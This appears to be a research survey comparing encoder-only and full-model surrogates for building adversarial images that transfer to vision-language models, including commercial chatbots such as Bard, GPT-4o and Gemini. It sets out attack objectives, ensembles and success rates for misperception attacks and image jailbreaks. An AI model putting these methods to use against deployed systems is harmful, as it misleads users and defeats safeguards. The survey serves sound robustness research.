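# Encoder-only and full-model surrogates in transferred image attacks on vision-language models

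## Two ways to build an adversarial image from an open model

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted response. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small alterations can change the label an image classifier assigns. They can also affect vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a written prompt and produce text, such as a caption or an answer.

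The most direct way to make an adversarial image requires the model's weights, which the companies behind the best-known commercial systems keep private. An attacker can instead build the image using a surrogate, a model whose weights are public, and then submit it to the hidden model, called the victim. If the image also succeeds against the victim, it has transferred. The surrogate can be a complete open vision-language model (VLM) or only a vision encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers before any language processing starts. These two choices lead to different optimization problems.

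### The parts of a vision-language model

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write a typical VLM as a chain of three functions. In slightly simplified notation,

$$y = L(M(f(x)),\, p),$$

where $x$ is the image, $p$ the prompt and $y$ the text that comes out. The vision encoder $f$ divides the image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers, a feature vector, for each. The projector $M$ converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model $L$ then processes them alongside the prompt and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the Qwen2.5-VL models, the converted patches simply join the language model's input like any other token.

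The standard example is LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) and assembled largely from existing parts. Its encoder comes from CLIP, a family of paired image and text encoders trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Its language model is Vicuna, an open chatbot. Only the projector was new. It is a single matrix $W$, so $M(z) = Wz$. Training first adjusted only $W$, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then both $W$ and the language model, on 158,000 examples of instructions and replies. The encoder stayed frozen throughout. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) introduced the successor, LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and used a higher-resolution CLIP encoder.

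Newer models keep the three parts and retrain more of them. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team started from SigLIP-2, a public encoder similar in purpose to CLIP, and trained it further. They then trained the projector alone on about 67 billion tokens, and finally all three parts together on roughly two trillion more. Qwen3-VL also passes features from three levels of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model, so for this model $f(x)$ stands for several sets of features. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) surveys current practice and finds that most developers still begin with an existing encoder. A few train their own from scratch, and some recent projects introduce images during the language model's own pretraining.

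Two VLMs from different groups may therefore be built on the same public encoder, even though each has its own projector and often a different language model. This shared encoder is the main reason to expect an adversarial image made on an encoder alone to transfer to VLMs. There is less reason to expect this with newer models, because joint training can make their encoders differ from the public version the attacker has.

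### The two objectives

Both kinds of attack add a perturbation $\delta$ to the image under a budget $\epsilon$, usually written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. If pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The attacker chooses a quantity $J$ that measures progress towards the goal and computes its gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction of change that raises $J$ for each pixel. The attacker then takes a small step in that direction, brings any change that exceeds the budget back within it, and repeats the cycle, typically for dozens or hundreds of rounds. This procedure, called projected gradient descent, uses the same calculus as neural network training but changes the input while keeping the weights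 fixed.

A full-model attack reads $J$ at the end of the chain. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google’s Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, who tried both kinds of attack on Google's chatbot, use the log-likelihood of a target sentence $s = (s_1, \dots, s_T)$:

$$J_{\text{full}}(\delta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P\big(s_t \mid x+\delta,\ p,\ s_{<t}\big).$$

$P$ is the probability that the surrogate assigns to the next token of the sentence, given the altered image, the prompt and the tokens before it. Raising the sum makes the surrogate more likely to write $s$. LLaVA's training maximizes the same kind of quantity, but it uses the correct answer instead of $s$ and adjusts the model's weights instead of the image's pixels.

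An encoder-only attack reads $J$ immediately after $f$. In its simplest form it pushes the features of the altered image away from those of the original:

$$J_{\text{enc}}(\delta) = \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad J_{\text{enc}}(\delta) = -\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big).$$

Dong and colleagues use the squared distance on the left. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the cosine similarity on the right, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Neither formula contains a prompt, a target sentence or a language model. To steer the victim towards particular content, the attacker can instead pull the image's features towards those of a chosen target image. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) do this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, and in a second version they pull the features towards the vector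 CLIP's text encoder gives a target caption.

Encoder-only attacks vary widely in strength, so a weak result for one is poor evidence about the whole approach. Mei and colleagues tested several variants on LLaVA-1.5, scoring its captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. The model scored 115.5 on clean images. With a budget of 4/255, an attack using cosine similarity on the patch features lowered the score to 7.1, while the same attack with Euclidean distance lowered it to 39.6. A third variant applied the cosine loss to CLIP's class token, a single vector that summarizes the whole image, and lowered the score to 25.5. The class token is a poor target because LLaVA's language model receives the patch features but not the class token, so the attack affects the model's input only indirectly. Under the simplifying assumptions of Mei and colleagues, the indirect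 effect is at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ of the direct one for an image of $n$ patches, or a little under a fifth for 256 patches.

### What each gradient passes through

Write $z = f(x+\delta)$ for the features and $h = M(z)$ for their projected form. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\delta J_{\text{enc}} = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_z J_{\text{enc}},$$

$$\nabla_\delta J_{\text{full}} = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_h J_{\text{full}}.$$

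Both lines contain the factor $\partial z/\partial \delta$, which measures how each feature changes with each pixel. A full-model attack is therefore also an attack on the encoder, since pixels affect the text only through the encoder's features. The second line also contains a factor for the projector, which is $W^\top$ in the original LLaVA, and the factor $\nabla_h J_{\text{full}}$, which is computed by backpropagating through every layer of the language model.

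The extra factors change the direction in which the attack pushes the features. An encoder-only attack takes that direction from the geometry of the feature space, while a full-model attack takes it from how a particular projector and language model respond to features. This extra information can help against the surrogate itself. In tests by Mei and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5, the stronger of two full-model attacks cut the caption score to 3.1 and the accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, to zero. Their encoder-only attack left a caption score of 7.1 and an accuracy of 10.1 percent. Only tests on other models can show whether a direction tuned so closely to one model keeps its effect on another.

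Computing the gradient through the full model takes more memory than computing it through the encoder alone, because the computer has to hold the intermediate results of every layer the gradient crosses, and language models are much larger than their encoders. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, report that the encoder holds 18 percent of the parameters of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 1.6 percent of those of FastVLM-7B. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL uses the same encoder as the 3B version, where it accounts for only 0.9 percent of the larger model's parameters. Three groups have measured the practical effect.

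| Measurement | Full-model attack | Encoder-only attack |
|---|---|---|
| Memory used on an 80 GB graphics card (Zini and colleagues) | 44–47% | 13–16% |
| Time per image, Qwen2.5-VL-3B (Zini and colleagues) | over 20 minutes, without success | about 100 seconds |
| Time per image, BLIP-2 against CLIP as surrogate (Zhang and colleagues) | 28.4 seconds | 5.6–10.3 seconds |
| Time for a full captioning test, LLaVA-1.5-7B (Mei and colleagues) | 25.5–41.9 hours | 8.5 hours |

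In the last two rows, the encoder-only attack is roughly three to five times faster than the full-model attack. Mei and colleagues claim an eightfold saving, but they compared the full-model attack with a version of their own that runs for 50 rounds instead of 100, and they extrapolated the full-model hours from a subset of the images. The failed 20-minute run reported by Zini and colleagues is weak evidence about full-model attacks in general, given how well such attacks did on LLaVA-1.5.

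The full-model objective contains a prompt and an answer, so an attacker who wants to spoil both captions and answers to questions may have to optimize a separate image for each task, which a comparison of hours per image leaves out. An encoder-only attack involves no task, so the same image serves for both.

### Access and goals

An attacker with white-box access knows a model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. An attacker with black-box access can at most submit inputs and collect outputs. Some black-box methods query the victim many times to estimate a gradient. Zhang and colleagues allow no queries during the optimization, so the attack has to rely on transfer.

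Much of the encoder-only literature falls between these cases. Mei and colleagues call their main setting gray-box, meaning that the attacker has the victim's vision encoder but no other part of the model. Zini and colleagues make the same assumption but call it white-box access to the encoder. The assumption is realistic for a product built on a known public encoder. But the attacker optimizes the image against part of the victim itself, so a high success rate in this setting is not evidence that the attack transfers to an unfamiliar model.

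The attacker's goal matters as much as their access to the model. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack must produce an output that matches something the attacker chose in advance. Zini and colleagues tested both kinds on four open VLMs, attacking each through its own encoder with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (slightly under 13/255). Untargeted attacks succeeded on at least 93 percent of images for every model. Targeted attacks, which paired each source image with a random and mostly unrelated target, succeeded on 41 percent for Granite-Vision and 2 percent for Phi-3.5-Vision.

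With a gap that wide, a comparison of surrogates should hold the attack's goal fixed, but this is hard to do. Dong and colleagues point out that an image has many correct descriptions, so if a full-model attack only makes one of them less likely, the model may still give another. They therefore aimed their full-model attack at a specific wrong sentence, while their encoder-only attack pushed the image's features away from those of the original. They counted either attack as a success if the chatbot got the main object wrong, but the two attacks differed in objective as well as surrogate.

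A larger difference separates misperception attacks from image jailbreaks. A misperception attack makes the victim model describe or classify an image wrongly, and the person harmed is usually an honest user. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) considers a third party who manipulates an image so that users trust a false caption or follow a link to a malicious website. In a jailbreak, the user is typically the attacker. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) defines an image jailbreak as an image that, together with a harmful prompt, elicits a harmful and useful response that the model would not otherwise give. The paper optimizes a single image to raise the likelihood of such responses across a dataset of harmful prompts, which is the full-model objective summed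 over the dataset.

A misperception attack can succeed while the language model works normally, describing accurately enough features that no longer match the picture. A jailbreak has to change how the language model responds to a request stated plainly in the prompt. Distance from the original features does not measure compliance, and it is not obvious which target picture would represent it. Jailbreaks therefore lend themselves to full-model objectives, while misperception attacks use both encoder-only and full-model objectives. Comparing a failed full-model jailbreak with a successful encoder-only misperception attack would change both the task and the surrogate, making it impossible to tell which caused the difference.

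### Two conditions for encoder-only transfer

Suppose the victim has encoder $f_V$, projector $M_V$ and language model $L_V$, and the attacker has optimized a perturbation $\delta$ on a different encoder, the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues give two conditions for the attack to succeed. First, $\delta$ must disturb the features that $f_V$ computes, even though $f_V$ may differ from the surrogate in patch size or training data. Second, that disturbance must pass through $M_V$ and $L_V$ and change the output text.

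The first condition holds by construction when surrogate and victim share an encoder, but it can fail badly when their encoders differ, as tests by Mei and colleagues illustrate. Images optimized on OpenAI's CLIP with a budget of 8/255 reduced the caption score of LLaVA-1.5, which contains that encoder, from 115.5 to 3.7. Images optimized on the same CLIP with twice the budget reduced MiniGPT-4's score from 96.7 to 55.2, and Qwen-VL's only from 138.5 to 131.2, although Qwen-VL's encoder is a larger member of the CLIP family. Images optimized on a version of CLIP that other researchers had hardened against adversarial images transferred better, reducing MiniGPT-4's score to 8.9 and Qwen-VL's to 101.4.

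For the second condition there is a partial guarantee. Mei and colleagues prove that with a linear projector $W$,

$$\|M(f(x+\delta)) - M(f(x))\| \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(W)\, \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(W)$, the smallest singular value of the matrix, is the least factor by which $W$ can scale a vector. If it is above zero, no disturbance of the features can vanish on the way to the language model. The proof is short, because the projected difference is just $W$ applied to the original difference.

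The guarantee covers the original LLaVA but not LLaVA-1.5, the model used in most of the experiments just described, because LLaVA-1.5's projector is a two-layer network. Projectors that compress can discard some changes entirely. The one in Qwen3-VL, for example, merges four neighbouring feature vectors into one. The inequality also only bounds the change in the language model's input, and the model may still give the same answer when its input changes.

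How much of the disturbance reaches the output depends partly on the prompt. With a budget of 4/255, the attack that all but destroyed LLaVA-1.5's captions did much less damage on VQAv2, a set of general questions about pictures, where accuracy fell from 74.5 to 38.4 percent. Mei and colleagues trace the difference to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights the parts of its input. In their measurements, the model put more weight on the words of the prompt when answering questions than when writing captions (0.47 against 0.35), and somewhat less on the image. Some questions can also be guessed correctly from their wording alone.

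A full-model attack must meet the same two conditions on an unfamiliar victim, and the second is harder to meet when the attack targets a particular sentence. The victim's projector and language model must then turn the disturbed features into the same text that the surrogate's modules produced from them, whereas an untargeted misperception attack succeeds with any wrong answer.

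## Direct comparisons of the two kinds of surrogate

Dong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each ran encoder-only and full-model attacks against the same victims, and the encoder-only attacks did better overall in both studies. Neither study isolates the effect of the surrogate type, because the attacks also used different encoders, which may account for much of the gap. An ideal test would attack one open VLM twice, through its output and through its encoder alone, with the same goal, budget and optimizer, and then try both sets of images on victims with unrelated encoders.

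### Google's Bard in 2023

Dong and colleagues tested Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini, in September 2023. They took 100 images from an adversarial-attack competition dataset, allowed pixel changes of up to 16/255 and asked Bard to describe the results. The encoder-only attack optimized the images jointly against the encoders of CLIP and the open VLM BLIP-2, plus ViT-B/16, a general-purpose image network. The full-model attack optimized them against the complete VLMs BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. Both attacks ran for 500 rounds with the same optimizer, which favours perturbations that work on every surrogate.

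The encoder-only images made Bard misidentify the main object in 22 cases, and the full-model images in 10. Mistakes about number, colour or background did not count. In one case Bard took a panda's face for a painting of a woman's face. Bard also refused to process five of the encoder-only images and one of the full-model images, so refusals cannot explain the gap.

Dong and colleagues suggest that vision encoders resemble one another while language models differ greatly, especially since commercial chatbots tend to use much larger language models than the open surrogates do. If so, a perturbation tuned only to encoders would keep more of its effect on Bard than one tuned to BLIP-2's language model. They did not test this possible explanation, and they could not know which encoder Bard contained.

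With 100 images per attack, the size of the gap is uncertain. Treating the two sets of outcomes as independent samples gives a rough 95 percent interval of

$$0.12 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.22 \times 0.78}{100} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100}} \approx 0.12 \pm 0.10,$$

or 2 to 22 percentage points. The two attacks appear to have started from the same 100 images, so a paired analysis would be better, but it requires the number of images that fooled Bard under both attacks. If all ten of the full-model successes were among the 22, the interval would shrink to about 6 to 18 points. If none were, it would widen to about 1 to 23. The encoder-only attack probably was the better of the two, then, by a margin that could be large or negligible.

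It is not clear that the encoder-only attack did better because it left out the language model. Its ensemble contained three quite different encoders, whereas the three models in the full-model attack had roughly the same encoder. Mei and colleagues list MiniGPT-4's encoder as BLIP-2's, and *Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes the encoders of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP as similar.

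A small ablation by Dong and colleagues suggests that this matters. They repeated the encoder-only attack on 20 images with every combination of the three encoders:

| Encoders attacked | Success on Bard (20 images) |
|---|---|
| One | 0–5% |
| Two | 10–15% |
| Three | 20% |

No single encoder, including BLIP-2's, fooled Bard on more than one of 20 images. The study's closest match to a like-for-like comparison is between BLIP-2's encoder alone and three full models built around much the same encoder, which had ten successes in 100. This comparison shows no advantage to leaving out the language model, but it is far too small to show a disadvantage, because one success in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25 percent.

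The full-model attack was also the only targeted one, and making a model produce a chosen sentence is harder than degrading its output, even with full access to the victim. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein attacked the open VLM OpenFlamingo through its own output with a budget of 1/255. Ten rounds of the untargeted attack cut the caption score to 38.6, from 73.9 after one round, but ten rounds of the targeted attack never produced the target caption. The targeted attack needed 500 rounds to succeed on 56 percent of images and 5,000 to reach 83 percent. Dong and colleagues did not require Bard to write the target sentence, which reduces this disadvantage but may not remove it.

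An untargeted full-model attack would have had its own weakness. In examples from the paper by Mei and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5's captions under such an attack were wrong but often kept part of the original content, such as "in the water" or "running". Under the encoder-only attack, the captions described unrelated subjects, such as food or a game controller. These are a few selected examples, but they suggest that either full-model objective has a weakness that the encoder-only attack avoids.

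Dong and colleagues also tried the encoder-only images on three other commercial chatbots. The images succeeded on 45 percent of attempts against GPT-4V, 26 percent against Bing Chat (which refused another 30 percent) and 86 percent against Baidu's ERNIE Bot. They did not try the full-model images on these chatbots, so the higher figures cannot be used to compare the two surrogates.

### Captioning on six open models

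Zhang and colleagues offer a broader and more recent comparison. Their full-model baseline is the untargeted attack of Schlarmann and Hein, which lowers the likelihood of a correct output. Schlarmann and Hein designed it for an attacker who has the model's weights, and it includes nothing intended to help it transfer. In that setting, with a budget of 4/255, it reduced OpenFlamingo's caption score from 84.0 to 1.7, below the score of about 3.0 for captions shuffled at random among the images. Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on BLIP-2 and tested the resulting images on other models.

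They compared it with three earlier encoder-only attacks, all run on CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used version of CLIP. Cui and colleagues' attack moves the image's features away from those of a matching text. Dong and colleagues' attack moves them away from those of the original image. VT-Attack simultaneously disturbs the patch features, the relations among them and the overall summary of the image. Every attack had a budget of 8/255, and the test images came from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs.

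Since an image has many acceptable captions, Zhang and colleagues used another VLM to judge the results. They gave it the original image and the victim's caption for the altered one, and asked whether the caption could reasonably describe the original. A "no" counted as a successful attack. The figures are percentages of images.

| Victim | Victim's encoder | Full-model attack on BLIP-2 | Cui and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | VT-Attack |
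|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.4 | 41.8 | 38.4 | 46.0 |
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 59.4 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | its own | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.2 | 31.6 |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 23.2 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 28.2 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 84.4 | 26.8 | 26.0 | 27.6 |

The encoder-only attacks lead by 10 to 40 points on LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo. Both models contain CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder that the attacker optimized against, so these two rows measure the encoder-only attacks' success with access to part of the victim. The BLIP-2 row similarly favors the full-model attack, which had access to the whole victim.

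Neither kind of attack used the encoders of the remaining victims, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL. Averaged over these three models, the full-model attack succeeded on 24.3 percent of images, the attack of Cui and colleagues on 23.5 percent and that of Dong and colleagues on 24.1 percent. Only VT-Attack did better, at 30.4 percent. If each figure is based on 1,000 images, as the paper's description of its datasets implies, chance could produce differences of about four points between two attacks on one victim. VT-Attack's leads over the full-model attack, of 4.6, 8.6 and 5.0 points, are therefore probably real. But VT-Attack is also more elaborate, was published later than the full-model baseline and was built specifically to disrupt the information VLMs extract from an image.

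The success rates for these three victims may also be close to the rate at which the judge rejects captions of unaltered images. Zhang and colleagues don't report that rate, but another of their results gives some indication of it. They adapted to VLMs an attack designed for image classifiers, which combines two techniques called PNA and PatchOut. On LLaVA-1.5, the average CLIP similarity between captions and images was 0.3153 under this attack and 0.3151 for unaltered images, yet the judge counted 17.6 percent of the attacks as successes. An average can hide changes in both directions, but a rejection rate somewhere in the teens for unaltered images seems likely. If so, an attack with a success rate of 23 percent mostly failed, and the near-ties on the three victims are largely between attacks that did little.

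The CLIP similarities follow the same pattern and do not depend on a judge. On OpenFlamingo, the full-model attack lowered the average similarity by 0.020, while the three encoder-only attacks lowered it by 0.096 to 0.126. On Kimi-VL, the full-model attack lowered it by 0.0066 and the encoder-only attacks by 0.0066 to 0.0074.

### What remains without the shared encoder

Zhang and colleagues repeated the captioning test on LLaVA-1.5 with other encoders as surrogates, which removed the overlap between surrogate and victim. One of these encoders, DINOv2, was trained on images without text.

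| Surrogate encoder | Cui and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | VT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LLaVA-1.5's own) | 41.8% | 38.4% | 46.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 28.4% | 21.0% | 28.4% |
| SigLIP | 19.8% | 24.6% | 28.4% |
| DINOv2-B | 16.0% | 16.4% | 19.2% |

With SigLIP as the surrogate, VT-Attack falls from 46.0 to 28.4 percent, which is exactly the success rate of the full-model attack made on BLIP-2. The other two encoder-only attacks do no better than that with any encoder LLaVA-1.5 does not contain, and usually do worse. So on LLaVA-1.5, the whole advantage of the encoder-only attacks disappears once they lose access to its encoder. (In the row for CLIP ViT-B/16, the results for Cui and colleagues and for VT-Attack agree in every printed digit across seven measures, which looks like a copying error. The SigLIP row supports the same conclusion without it.)

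Changing the victim's encoder has a similar effect to changing the surrogate's. When LLaVA-1.5 used a hardened version of CLIP as its encoder, images that Mei and colleagues had optimized on the original CLIP lowered LLaVA's caption score only from 102.4 to 100.4.

These results do not show that the full-model attack is better, because the surrogates also have different encoders. BLIP-2 contains EVA-CLIP, an encoder related to CLIP, and EVA-CLIP may be a better or worse starting point than SigLIP or a smaller CLIP. Zhang and colleagues did not compare an attack on BLIP-2's encoder alone with the attack on the whole model, so their results cannot separate the effect of the encoder from that of the language model.

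Sharing an encoder with the target does not guarantee success either. Used on its own, PNA also attacked CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder inside LLaVA-1.5, but it succeeded on only 22.6 percent of images. The full-model attack had a higher success rate even though it used a different encoder. Zhang and colleagues think such methods fail because they mainly alter the class token instead of the patch features.

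### Classification and question answering

The same study also tests classification and question answering, and the encoder-only attacks have a more convincing lead on one of these tasks. For classification, the victims assigned very small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset to one of ten categories. For question answering, they answered questions from TextVQA. The eight victims were the six open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

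The success rates that Zhang and colleagues report here appear to be plain error rates, which include mistakes the victim models make without any attack. The study defines success as turning a correct answer into an incorrect one. Unaltered images would score zero under that definition, but the study lists 17.5 percent for them in classification.

Several of the printed averages also do not match the rows they summarize. The largest discrepancy is in the full-model attack's average for question answering. The printed figure is 62.6 percent, which would put it ahead of every earlier encoder-only attack, but its eight results actually average 59.2 percent, the lowest of any attack tested. The table below gives averages recomputed from the individual results. It also gives averages for the five victims not known to share an encoder with either surrogate: Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, Kimi-VL, GPT-4o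 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Error rate | Classification, all eight | Classification, five | Questions, all eight | Questions, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 17.5% | 10.1% | 42.0% | 21.1% |
| Full-model attack on BLIP-2 | 38.2% | 25.9% | 59.2% | 46.2% |
| Cui and colleagues | 49.9% | 37.0% | 60.8% | 47.4% |
| Dong and colleagues | 43.6% | 37.0% | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| VT-Attack | 57.9% | 43.3% | 61.8% | 48.8% |

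In classification, the encoder-only attacks lead by 11 to 17 points on the five victims without a known shared encoder. All three encoder-only attacks beat the full-model attack on each of these victims. On GPT-4o, for instance, they produced error rates of 21.0 to 27.2 percent, against 12.4 percent for the full-model attack and 2.2 percent with no attack. A shared encoder cannot explain the lead, at least on the three open models, whose encoders are known to differ. This is the best evidence in either study that encoder-only surrogates can transfer better even when the victim does not share their encoder.

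The CIFAR-10 comparison covers only one task and one full-model surrogate. The pictures are 32 pixels wide, so the victims receive them greatly enlarged and blurred, which may make their features unusually easy to disturb. Consistent with this, VT-Attack images made on CLIP and full-model images made on BLIP-2 caused the same rate of classification errors on BLIP-2, 82.8 percent. In captioning, the two attacks scored 27.6 and 84.4 percent respectively. When a transferred attack does as well as one with complete access to the victim, the task is probably not a demanding test of transfer.

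The attacks differ little on question answering, where the four averages lie within about three points of one another whether or not the shared-encoder victims are included. Even for LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder the attackers had, the error rate rose only from 51.2 percent on unaltered images to between 60.6 and 63.2 percent under the encoder-only attacks, and to 58.8 percent under the full-model attack. Models already make many mistakes on unaltered images, which leaves much less room for an attack to raise the error rate.

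### Attention maps and a stronger encoder-only attack

Zhang and colleagues infer that attacks may transfer poorly between models with different encoders because the attacks focus on parts of the image that the victim does not use. They mapped which patches of an image matter most to each model and compared the top 20 percent. For LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP ViT-L/14, 11.2 percent of the patches in either selection appeared in both, and the patch ranks were almost uncorrelated, at 0.03.

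An overlap of 0.112 is about what chance would produce. Two random selections of a fifth of the patches share 4 percent of all patches on average and together cover 36 percent, a ratio of 0.11. The mismatch is a poor explanation of the transfer results, because LLaVA-1.5 overlaps no more with its own encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, than with CLIP ViT-B/16, for which the figure is 0.109, yet attacks on its own encoder succeed far more often. The shared encoder must therefore help transfer through something other than patch overlap. The most obvious candidate is that it produces the same features from the same pixels.

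Attention may still affect how much an attack achieves with a given encoder. Zhang and colleagues found somewhat better agreement with LLaVA-1.5 when they used a map of the regions that CLIP associates with a caption of the image (an overlap of 0.223 and a correlation of 0.33). Hiding those regions also removed more of the key words from the models' captions than hiding the same number of random patches. VT-Attack's changes were almost uncorrelated with these regions (0.05).

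Grounding-Driven Attack is an encoder-only attack with CLIP as its surrogate. It uses CLIP's text encoder and an automatically written caption to decide which parts of the image to alter most. It then pushes the image away from its caption, from its original features and from the original features of each object the caption names.

In captioning, the new attack succeeded on 55.4 percent of images with LLaVA-1.5 as the victim, 39.0 percent with Qwen2.5-VL, 41.2 percent with InternVL3 and 33.2 percent with Kimi-VL. These gains of 5 to 10 points over VT-Attack widen the lead over the full-model attack to between 10 and 18 points on the three victims with different encoders. The new attack also beat VT-Attack against LLaVA-1.5 when SigLIP replaced CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate, succeeding on 34.2 percent of images compared with 28.4 percent. With DINOv2 the two were nearly level, at 19.6 and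 19.2 percent.

Part of this gain comes from a looser limit on the perturbation. For the other attacks, 8/255 is the most that any pixel may change. For Grounding-Driven Attack it is the average allowance over the image. A pixel whose relevance score is $m$ times the image's average may change by

$$(0.2 + 0.8m) \times \frac{8}{255}$$

under the default setting, or about 21/255 where $m = 3$. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same limit to every pixel, success fell to 48.8 percent on LLaVA-1.5, 31.2 percent on Qwen2.5-VL and 35.4 percent on InternVL3. VT-Attack's figures were 46.0, 31.4 and 31.6. At an equal maximum change, then, the new objective brings a few points on two of the victims and nothing on Qwen2.5-VL.

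Zhang and colleagues strengthened all the encoder-only attacks for a captioning test on commercial models. They used three versions of CLIP at once, and they varied the image during optimization so that the perturbation would not depend on one exact input.

| Victim | Cui and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | VT-Attack | Grounding-Driven Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.0% | 45.7% | 64.3% | 80.0% |
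| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.6% | 36.9% | 58.5% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 53.3% | 63.7% | 81.7% |

Without these additions, Grounding-Driven Attack had succeeded on only 16.6 percent of images against GPT-4o and 12.4 percent against Gemini. The ensemble and the input variation together added 54 to 63 points, nearly twice the gap of 30 to 34 points between the weakest and strongest encoder-only objectives on the same two models. The test did not include the full-model attack, which might also have improved a great deal with the same two additions. The 81.7 percent on GPT-5.4 therefore shows that encoder-only attacks can work on a commercial model, but not that they work better than full-model attacks.

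Other studies also find that the make-up of the ensemble matters. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which concerns AI agents that shop on a user's behalf, lists open VLMs as its surrogates. Its attack on GPT-4o succeeded on 13 percent of attempts with Qwen-VL alone, 16 percent with LLaVA-1.6 alone, and 41 percent with both. Adding two more models raised the rate by only four points. The figures are rounded and the paper calls them descriptive, but the jump from one surrogate to two resembles what Dong and colleagues saw on Bard. More variety does not always help, though. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), adding BLIP-2 to an ensemble of CLIP models improved the attack against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 but weakened it against Claude 3.5.

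### Comparisons within a single model

Experiments by Mei and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the language model because both kinds of attack use the same encoder. LLaVA-1.5 is both the surrogate and the victim, so the experiments can measure transfer between tasks but not between models. The full-model attack has to be optimized for a particular task, and Mei and colleagues tested it with the victim performing a different one. The perturbation budget was 4/255. Results are CIDEr scores for captioning and percent accuracy for the two question sets, VQAv2 and OK-VQA. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

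| Attack | Captions | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| Full-model, optimized for captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| Full-model, optimized for VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| Full-model, optimized for OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| Encoder-only, no task | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

The full-model attack beats the encoder-only attack on the questions it was optimized for, by 13.1 points on VQAv2 and 7.3 on OK-VQA. On any other task it does worse than the encoder-only attack, even though the encoder, projector and language model are the same. For example, an image optimized for VQAv2 questions lowers the caption score by only about half. The gradient from the language model evidently fits the perturbation to a particular kind of prompt and answer, so the perturbation does less damage when these change.

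That supports the explanation Dong and colleagues gave for Bard, since a perturbation that loses strength when only the task changes might well lose more when the language model changes too. But the loss is uneven. The images optimized for captions still cut OK-VQA accuracy to 25.7 percent, not far from the encoder-only attack's 21.9. A caption describes the whole picture, so an attack on it may have to disturb the features more generally than an attack on one short answer. The full-model attack in this table was also the weaker of the two that Mei and colleagues ran, and they do not report how the stronger one carried over to other tasks.

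They also combined the two approaches by adding the language model's internal states to the encoder-only objective. At 4/255 this changed the caption score from 7.1 to 7.3 on one dataset and from 6.3 to 5.4 on another, while the running time nearly quadrupled. Once the encoder's features are thoroughly disturbed, the language model's gradient apparently adds little, at least for an untargeted attack on captions.

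Another experiment by Mei and colleagues shows that attacking an encoder alone does not ensure transfer. They took the encoders out of two complete VLMs, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, and used them as surrogates with a budget of 16/255. The resulting images lowered the caption scores of the models the encoders came from to 9.1 and 19.3, but had almost no effect on any other victim. LLaVA-1.5, which scores 115.5 on unaltered images, still scored 114.5 and 119.4. Mei and colleagues suspect that the encoders had become specialized during training with their language models, and a plot of the features shows the encoders of LLaVA-1.5, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL in separate clusters. If they are right, CLIP is a good surrogate partly because so many victims contain it or something close to it.

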